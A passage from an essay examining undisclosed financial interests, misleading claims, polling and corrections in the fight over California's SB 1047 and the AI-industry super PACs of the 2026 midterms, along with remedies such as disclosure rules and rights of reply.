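Fei-Fei Li argued against the bill in Fortune on 6 August 2024, in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill...* (Li, 2024). Fortune's author line described her as a computer scientist "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI'" and didn't name a company. But Li had founded a startup, World Labs, which Fortune had covered three months earlier. That article (Goldman, 2024) relayed a Reuters report that the startup's investors included a16z and Radical Ventures, a venture-capital firm that Li had joined as a scientific partner the year before.

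Lovely complained in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited Li had mentioned that a16z was backing her company. He wrote this after the veto, so by his account Fortune had not added a disclosure in the nearly two months since it published her article. Fortune China (2024) reprinted the article on 10 August and ended it with the translator's name and the usual disclaimer that the views were the author's own. Fortune may have since added a disclosure to the original.

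People who relied on Li's authority also left out her company. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, gave her academic titles. Pelosi said that people viewed Li as California's top AI academic. On 26 August, Fortune (2024) called her a Stanford computer scientist and former Google researcher. After the veto, Fortune (2024) did mention the company when reporting her opposition, describing her as someone "whose AI startup World Labs has raised $230 million". That sentence doesn't name the investors, but Fortune's profile *Fei-Fei Li* lists a16z first among the three firms that led the funding.

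In Li's defense, World Labs had not yet launched publicly when she wrote, and a founder may not want to announce her company in an author line. World Labs had $230 million in total, so it was very unlikely to spend $100 million on computing power for one model, and the bill would probably never have applied to it. Magazines also write their own author lines, so the omission may have been Fortune's as much as hers.

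Li argued that SB 1047 would do particular harm to developers "already at a disadvantage to today's tech giants". World Labs, which she founded, was one of those developers. The magazine that printed her argument should have disclosed this beside it, which would have taken half a sentence.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025, a group of investors and AI executives set up Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that backs candidates who want light regulation of AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarizes the network's structure and an analysis by The Intercept of Federal Election Commission records. The founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent heavily in 2024 to defeat politicians the industry disliked. The network has a main committee and two affiliates, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and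 American Mission, which supports Republicans.

The super PAC's big donors are a16z and its two founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. The investors Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, and Ron Conway, whom Astral Codex Ten suspected of influencing Newsom's veto, also gave money. Federal law requires super PACs to report their donors, so reporters soon knew all of this. The network also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors, so the public can't find out whose interests are behind that money.

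The network's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. In *Alex Bores*, an article asking for support, he wrote that the super PAC had pledged at least $10 million against him and that its founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him.

According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, the advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, taking donations from its employees, and accepting help from rival PACs. NewsGhana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate* reported that some of them accused him of building and selling technology used for deportations. Bores says he left Palantir in 2019 because of its work for the immigration authorities, and his campaign sent a legal letter calling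 the advertisements false and defamatory. Lonsdale, whose company had done that work, helped fund the network.

A super PAC has to name itself in its ads, but federal law doesn't require it to name its donors there. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Think Big spent the money against Bores, and most of Think Big's money came from Leading the Future. So a Manhattan voter who wanted to know who had funded the ads about Palantir would have had to look up Think Big, trace its money to Leading the Future, and then look up that group's donors.

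Leading the Future did not hide its purpose from people who follow politics. It says on its website that it promotes an agenda "for AI innovation". If Bores's account is right, it told other politicians exactly why it was attacking him, in order to deter them. It told voters about his job at Palantir, presumably because that was more likely to change their minds. Political advertisers of all parties choose their subjects this way, and some Democrats will have found the job relevant. But the campaign did not disclose the interest behind it alongside its claims.

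Readers could more easily treat the two sides' polls with suspicion because they knew who had paid for each. In March, Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules for AI, each gave its own poll to Transformer. Public First's poll put Bores in the lead with 20% of the vote, and Leading the Future's put him at 11%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

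Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, by 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted. It's hard to credit the advertisements against him with the result. Super PACs that favor AI safety had spent well over twice as much for him as Leading the Future had spent against him, and Lasher had the retiring congressman's endorsement and at least $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

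### The November results and the money

The networks then became much less active. The Intercept found that they had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won, with two races still undecided. Many of them had safe seats, so the success rate is weak evidence of the group's influence. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, including Scott Wiener.

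Leading the Future's riskier bets went badly. It spent more than $4 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, and she lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the election as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors, though Republicans lost in many places for reasons unrelated to AI. Brockman had already withdrawn a further gift of $25 million in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

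The sums that journalists quote for all this measure different things:

| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $125 million | What the Leading the Future network says it raised in the second half of 2025 | HR NEWS |
| $50.3 million | What its main committee reported raising directly | HR NEWS |
| $25 million | Gifts from Greg and Anna Brockman | HR NEWS |
| $25 million | Gifts from Andreessen and Horowitz in 2025, half from each | HR NEWS |
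| Over $8 million | Spending against Bores | Scripps News |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| Over $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| $116 million | Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions over the whole election cycle, mainly to Republicans | Miller and colleagues |
| $50 million | The Brockmans' contributions over the cycle, mainly to Republican campaigns | Miller and colleagues |

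The large gap between the first two rows is most likely because the larger figure includes pledges or money held elsewhere in the network. If the Brockmans and the two a16z founders gave their 2025 money to the main committee, almost all of its money came from one married couple and two business partners. A voter could learn that from the filings. The $116 million shouldn't be read as spending on AI policy, because Andreessen and Horowitz have other political interests, including cryptocurrency.

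### Hendrycks, the foundations and Anthropic

Some people who want AI regulation have financial interests too. Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. The bill's yearly outside audits could have brought business to companies like Gray Swan, so he had a financial interest to disclose when he argued for the bill.

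Opponents found and publicized Hendrycks's financial interest. According to Astral Codex Ten, he then gave away about $20 million in AI company equity, apparently his share of Gray Swan. The blog's author, who supported the bill, says that "trolls" had tried to turn the shares into a conflict of interest. That's unfair to them, because a conflict of interest exists whether or not it changes what anyone does. Giving away the equity went further than disclosure because it removed the interest, but people had already read his earlier statements without knowing about it. It would be unreasonable to ask a16z to do the same, because a venture-capital firm that gave away its shares would have no business left.

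Most groups that work on AI risk depend on donations. Andreessen noted in his essay that their wealthy donors had until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. A more lasting source was Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave the Center for AI Safety several million dollars and listed the grants in a public database. Readers can look up those interests, but grant recipients seldom mention them when they make claims about AI.

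Unlike a share, a grant doesn't rise in value when a bill passes. But a group whose donors fear AI would probably lose its income if it concluded that AI was safe, so Andreessen's line about people "paid to be doomers" is partly right. The incentive is weaker than an investor's, since nobody gets rich from it, but it can be just as steady.

Anthropic's interest is the closest match to a16z's. Scripps News reports that the company supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised. Anthropic sells AI models and was paying to elect politicians who want tighter rules on companies that do so. It may be sincerely worried, but it may also expect rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to meet, as the Bootlegger theory predicts. HR NEWS says that this side has its own transparency problem, and a voter who saw a Public First advertisement for Bores would have had to trace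 committee names in much the same way.

### What a reader gains from disclosure

In the comments on one of Gary Marcus's newsletter posts, a reader pointed out that a16z had financed Li's company and advised being skeptical of everything when an author fails to declare a conflict of interest. Another reader, who had not known about the investment, thanked the first for mentioning it. The investment should have affected how much weight readers gave Li's word, but not their opinion of her argument about the shutdown clause, which depended on the wording of the bill.

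To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a disinterested expert opposes 80% of bad bills and 20% of good ones, while an expert with money at stake opposes 95% of bad bills and 70% of good ones. If a bill is initially as likely to be bad as good, the disinterested expert's opposition raises the chance that it's bad to 80%, while the other expert's opposition raises it to only about 58%. A legislator who took Li for a disinterested academic, when she was also a startup founder with venture-capital backing, may have given her opposition more weight than it warranted.

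Interests can also make testimony stronger evidence. In the same example, the interested expert supports 30% of good bills and only 5% of bad ones, so his support raises the chance that a bill is good to about 86%. Anthropic's willingness to work on SB 1047, which would probably have covered its models, might likewise deserve extra weight if the bill was bad for the company. Andreessen would say the bill was good for Anthropic, so people can agree on what a company owns and still disagree about whether a bill would help or hurt it.

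Disclosure can even backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar up close gave them estimates, and some advisers earned more if the guesser guessed high. When the guessers knew this, those advisers exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their guesses were less accurate than when they didn't know.

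The guessers could not walk up to the jar, but someone who learns that a16z holds shares in nearly a hundred AI companies can read SB 1047's definition of a covered model.

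## Is it fair to hold essays and lobbying to these standards?

Andreessen and a16z never agreed to standards of correction, disclosure and response to criticism. Their defenders can argue that readers know a manifesto is not a scientific paper, that the law deliberately protects lobbying, and that investors already lose money when they are wrong. They can add that advocates of AI regulation may behave no better.

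### Readers know what a manifesto is

A manifesto is written to rally people. Nobody expects a correction to the Communist Manifesto, and anyone who opens an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World" knows it won't be a balanced survey. A lobbyist's letter is one-sided too, because the other side writes its own. If every essayist had to hedge like a scientist, fewer people outside universities would write, and the debate would lose some of those who build and fund the technology.

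This is a good defense of a writer's tone, choice of facts and forecasts, because readers can discount a line like "AI will save the world" for enthusiasm. They can't do that with a checkable claim, such as that developers have solved the black-box problem. The claim is either true or false, and knowing that investors exaggerate doesn't tell readers whether this claim is an exaggeration. Readers who ignore everything investors say about a bill will also miss what investors get right, such as a16z's point that the July text of SB 1047 set no minimum cost for fine-tuning.

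Even professional advocates have a duty to correct themselves. The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer argue one side as hard as he likes, but he must not knowingly tell a court something false, and he must correct any false statement of material fact he has already made to it. That duty applies in court, so it did not cover Ramaswamy's letter to Wiener, but it shows that a wholly partisan writer can still correct his errors.

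The argument that essays and lobbying should be held to looser standards is weakest for evidence given to a legislature. a16z used the same sentence about the "black box" nature of AI models in an open letter to President Biden and in its submission to the House of Lords. Biden's staff might have read the letter as rhetoric, but the Lords committee had asked for evidence.

### What the law allows

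If a state could punish people for misdescribing a bill, it could use that power against the bill's opponents, and the politicians they were criticizing might control how it was used. Founders without lawyers would probably be the first to stop speaking out. American courts take this concern seriously, which led to the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects people from certain lawsuits over their attempts to influence government.

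According to a Department of Justice speech, the doctrine began with a fight in the 1950s between Pennsylvania's railroads and truckers over long-distance freight. The railroads hired a public relations firm to campaign for laws against trucks, and the firm passed off its material as the views of independent citizens. The truckers sued under antitrust law and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. The Court agreed that the technique fell far short of accepted ethical standards, but held that antitrust law did not regulate political campaigns. In a 1965 case, Pennington, it extended the protection to lobbying of officials, whatever the lobbyist's purpose. In a 1972 opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the Court said misrepresentations were "condoned in the political arena" but not in court proceedings.

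The First Amendment doesn't protect people from lawsuits over libel and other intentional falsehoods, according to the legal treatise chapter *The exceptions to the immunity*, but the Noerr-Pennington doctrine has never had a general exception for misconduct. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Antitrust and Corruption* argues that the Supreme Court should overrule the doctrine, because nobody has a constitutional right to deceive agencies or file false statements. Overruling it would change little here, since no competitor is suing a16z under antitrust law. The First Amendment would remain a bigger obstacle to punishing false claims about a bill, which usually defame nobody. In 2012 the Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, partly because it feared giving the government a general power to punish falsehood.

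Several narrower rules do cover false statements:

- **Federal law.** Knowingly and willfully lying about a material fact in a matter before the federal government is a crime, with up to five years in prison. In Congress, this covers only administrative papers and the investigations or reviews of bodies such as committees. Witnesses who lie under oath can also face perjury charges.
- **California's lobbying law.** Public.Law's *Government Code section 86205* gives the text, which forbids any "lobbyist or lobbying firm" to deceive an official about a material fact relevant to pending legislation.
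- **California's SB 53.** The 2025 law forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and caps the penalty, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025).
- **Contempt of Parliament.** Either House at Westminster can treat deliberately misleading a committee as contempt. In 2016 the Commons formally admonished two former News of the World executives for misleading a committee about phone hacking. Parliamentary privilege also protects witnesses, so nobody can sue them over their evidence.
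- **The marketing rule.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids registered investment advisers to put a material fact in an advertisement unless they have reason to believe they could substantiate it on demand. An advertisement here means, roughly, an offer of investment advice or of a stake in a private fund to more than one person.

The table shows how the rules apply to the main statements by Andreessen, a16z and their allies.

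| Statement | Nearest rule | Why the rule probably doesn't reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's essay and manifesto | SEC marketing rule | Neither offers readers a fund or investment advice |
| Black-box claim, letter to Biden | Federal false-statements law | Prosecutors would have to prove that signatories knew it was false |
| Black-box claim, Senate forum | Federal false-statements law | Prosecutors would need the same proof, and Schumer set the forum up outside the committee system |
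| Black-box claim, House of Lords | Contempt of Parliament | The Lords would have to find deliberate deception by a foreign firm |
| Y Combinator's claim about jail | California's ban on deceiving officials | The ban would apply only if a lobbyist or lobbying firm used the claim to deceive officials |
| a16z's letter to Wiener | California's ban on deceiving officials | Its chief legal officer wrote it, and the ban names only lobbyists and lobbying firms |

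The table omits SB 53's ban because a16z and Y Combinator don't develop frontier models. The ban could apply to OpenAI or Anthropic if they misled the public about the dangers of their own systems. Under the marketing rule, a16z would have needed grounds for thinking it could prove the black-box sentence to use it in an advertisement for a new fund, but it had no such duty when it made the same claim to the president.

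California tightened its lobbying law in 2026, but its ban on deceiving officials still names only lobbyists and lobbying firms, according to the text on GovBuddy's *AB 1736*. LegiScan's *CA AB1736* (2026) records that the governor signed AB 1736 on 13 July, after the Assembly passed it 74–0 and the Senate 36–0. According to the FPPC, the state's political ethics regulator, companies that employ lobbyists may no longer fake public support for or against a bill, or write to certain officials in the name of an invented person or of a real person who hasn't consented. The form letter on stopsb1047.com would probably still be legal, since real voters chose to send it.

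The free-speech objection is therefore a strong argument against fines or prosecutions, but it does not protect a16z from requests for a correction or from criticism, which is also free speech. The Supreme Court treated legal liability and ethics separately in 1961, when it ruled for the railroads but called their methods unethical.

### Do investors pay for being wrong?

On this view, investors need no outside judges because a venture capitalist who misjudges a technology loses his clients' money and eventually his clients, while a professor who makes the same mistake keeps his salary.

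That is true of many claims. If a16z overestimates how many companies will pay for AI software, its funds will do worse. It might even lose money on the black-box error if, for instance, it turned down a startup that sold interpretability tools because it thought the problem was solved.

Catastrophic risk is different. If a fund's shares will be worth *V* normally but zero after a global AI catastrophe, which has probability *q*, their expected value is (1 − *q*) × *V*. When *q* is 1%, a fund manager who wrongly believes it is zero overvalues the shares by about 1%, far less than the ordinary uncertainty about any startup. He has a 99% chance of appearing to be right, and if the catastrophe does happen, his investors lose everything along with everyone who never invested.

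Market pressure does little to keep claims about a bill accurate either. Suppose a law would cost a fund's companies $200 million, and a misleading claim lowers the law's chance of passing by two percentage points. The claim is worth $4 million to the fund, whether or not it is true. A false claim can hurt the firm only by damaging its reputation, and only if somebody checks.

The stock market did provide a test of the opponents' predictions. Astral Codex Ten looked at Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and found that they rose about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law the day before, so the veto should have raised share prices by about a third of the damage investors expected from the bill. The blog compared this with Uber, whose shares rose 35% after Californians voted to relax the state's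 rules on gig workers. That vote took place on the day of a presidential election, though, so other news probably moved the price as well.

This is good evidence against the more dramatic forecasts. If investors had expected the bill to cut these companies' value by 30%, the veto should have lifted their shares by about 10%. An expected 3% loss would have produced a rise of only about 1%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. Most of the startups a16z said it was defending have no share price. Nobody suffered a market penalty for having predicted disaster.

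### Errors on the side of regulation

Advocates of AI regulation have jobs, donors and sometimes company shares at stake, as Hendrycks did. If they exaggerate too, but only investors have to meet these standards, then the standards are just a way for one side to attack the other.

The bill's sponsors also made an error on their website. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, they wrote that the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "(and other models with similar capabilities)", and that these models "would cost over $100,000,000 to train". The first statement was right about the spring drafts, but it undermines the second, because a cheap model could have similar capabilities. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, made this point in Hyperdimensional the week Wiener introduced it. His *California's Effort to Strangle AI* noted that open models were already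 matching GPT-3.5 with a small fraction of its parameters.

Wiener's side responded well to criticism. In June he added the $100 million minimum to address that worry, according to MultiState. But he presented the change as a matter of emphasis, saying the bill had only ever been about the "absolute largest models", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened* said that the new definition "severely weakens" the bill. That is closer to the truth, because the new definition removed a whole class of future models from the bill.

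The sponsors did worse on correction. They put the new rule in the summary at the top of their page but left the old answer further down, with no date or note to explain the difference. The page also says that developers of derivative models have no new duties. The June amendments made that untrue for anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with enough computing power, so the page would have misled a company planning such a project.

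This doesn't excuse Y Combinator. Its claim that founders could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse was false under every version of the bill, while the sponsors' claim about cost became true in June. But both claims contradicted the bill's text when they were made, and neither side is known to have noted its error. Anyone who faults investors for not correcting their pages should also fault the sponsors.

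Other supporters did correct errors. In August 2024, The American Prospect published an article by Lovely and later added a note at the end saying that an earlier version had wrongly suggested an a16z partner had early access to a poll. Astral Codex Ten says in its main text that Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company. A footnote explains that his Gray Swan shares were worth far less, and that $20 million was the value of a stake he says he turned down in Elon Musk's company xAI, so the figure given above for his gift is wrong. The blog deserves credit for the footnote, but readers who skip it will still believe the wrong figure.

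### Who wrote the poll questions?

Both sides also commissioned polls, and the results depended heavily on who was asking. Lovely and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, report these figures for Californian voters in 2024:

| Poll | Support the bill | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, May | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI, July | 59% | 20% |
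| AIPI, early August | 65% | Not reported |
| California Chamber of Commerce, 9–12 August | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, late August | 70% | Not reported |
| AIPI and Dean Ball, 13–14 September | 62% | 25% |

In its question, the Chamber said the bill could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". The Chamber told Lovely that the wording came from the bill's section on penalties, but the bill would have covered almost no small startups.

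People had criticized AIPI's earlier polls too. AIPI's July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), included arguments on both sides, but AIPI had chosen them. AIPI responded to the criticism by writing the September questions with Ball. In the resulting poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, respondents heard, among other things, that opponents feared harm to open-source AI and more concentrated power in the industry. Support was 62%, three points from both the July and early August figures, so those two results held up better than the 70% from late August. Few of the 1,018 respondents can have known much about the bill beforehand, so even a fair question partly shaped their opinions. Still, inviting an opponent to help write the questions was about as good a response to criticism as anyone made during the fight over SB 1047.

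Accusations of loaded polling have continued. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology think tank ITIF accuses the firm Blue Rose Research of testing how well a false claim about AI and jobs would move voters towards the Democrats. ITIF is itself a party to the argument, though it concedes that the public's anxiety is real.

### Critics who could be answered

Ball's first post on SB 1047 was as hostile as anything a16z wrote. He said the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". But he quoted the definitions he was attacking, so readers could check his interpretation. He also warned that he wasn't a lawyer and might get legal details wrong, and said his argument assumed open-source AI was good for the world.

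Because Ball tied his objections to particular clauses, others could reply to them properly. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, one of the bill's defenders went through the objections and argued that the bill would cover no existing open model and few future ones, and that Ball had mistaken an optional exemption for the bill's main requirement. Ball later discussed the bill with Nathan Calvin, the sponsor's lawyer, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. A reader of Hyperdimensional could also list the objections that amendments had removed, which would not be possible for the claim that the bill would "let China take the lead".

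Ball also made mistakes. He wrote that a developer "who is wrong about their model's safety would be guilty of a felony", months before Y Combinator made essentially the same error about perjury. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the Chamber of Progress warned that failing to imagine every harm "could result in being charged with perjury" and cited Ball in the next point. It may have got the idea elsewhere, but a careful critic's mistake can make a careless critic's mistake seem more credible. In August, in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball told readers that many provisions had changed since his first post, but didn't say that he had misread the perjury clause.

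He did better at saying what would change his mind. He wrote that if AI became dangerous enough that releasing it without mandatory tests was "wildly irresponsible", something like the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to deal with it. He didn't think AI was that dangerous in 2024, but he promised to update his views if new evidence appeared. So his disagreement with Wiener was largely about how dangerous AI was and how much proof a legislature needs before it acts. That is more useful to a legislator than Andreessen's hitman test.

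In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Ball argued that the black-box problem was not solved, although the opposite claim would have helped him as an opponent of heavy regulation who likes open-source AI. He compared neural networks to markets and evolution, which no one designed or fully understands, and said the networks may never be perfectly explainable. He concluded that regulators shouldn't demand perfect explanations. People can dispute that conclusion, since a system nobody can explain may need more outside testing, but it rests on an accurate account of the science.

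*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), published by the research company Answer.AI, made another criticism that lawmakers could act on. It said that SB 1047 used the words "deploy" and "release" without defining them, and it proposed simple fixes. Releasing a model means publishing its weights, while deploying it means using it in a product or service, so a law aimed at deployment would leave publishers of open models largely alone. But such a law might not stop a malicious user who downloads the weights. Astral Codex Ten asked whether California should regulate al-Qaeda instead of Meta if terrorists fine-tuned a Meta model, and doubted that al-Qaeda would comply.

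*AI policy flame wars*, published in AI Political Pulse, a newsletter sympathetic to the bill, credited the "more substantial criticism" with persuading Wiener to add the $100 million threshold. It also said that a misleading viral post about the bill being "fast tracked" had overshadowed the serious debate. Its forecast that Andreessen and his allies would eventually lose was wrong. The careful critics got the text changed, but Newsom still vetoed the bill, for reasons that only partly matched theirs.

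### Corrections, interest statements and replies

The easiest remedy is a dated correction on the original page. For the black-box claim, a16z would need to write one sentence and send it to the Lords committee and the Senate. The sponsors of SB 1047 could have begun each answer on their site with the date of the bill text it described. The main obstacle is that opponents exploit admissions of error. Casado got little thanks for his, and critics who want more corrections should probably be kinder to the people who make them.

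Corrections don't help readers who never learn that an author has an interest. Medical journals ask authors to declare financial interests, and an opinion editor could ask every contributor whether they, their employer or their investors stand to gain or lose from the proposal. That question would have covered Li's stake in World Labs. The coin-jar experiment showed that people don't discount advice enough even when they know the adviser's interest, so the disclosure would work best next to a link to the bill.

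Both of those remedies depend on a willing author or publisher, but a right of reply in legislative records would not. Since 1988, the Australian Senate has let people who say that a senator harmed them in debate submit a response, which it can publish in its official record. A parliament could similarly let qualified outsiders attach short factual notes to published evidence. An interpretability researcher could then have added a note to a16z's submission saying that the black-box problem was still open.

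This would take more work than the other two. The Lords inquiry had over 900 pages of written evidence, and organized lobbies, including a16z, would be the most eager to add notes to it. Staff would have to reject irrelevant notes without appearing to take sides. In a more modest version, a committee would ask witnesses to confirm or correct their evidence before it publishes its report.

Staff of California's legislative committees already write an analysis of each bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 was 38 pages long and named the bill's sponsors, supporters and opponents. Staff could add a line to these analyses wherever a letter described wording that the legislature had since changed. Such notes would have helped readers of both a16z's letter and the sponsors' website.
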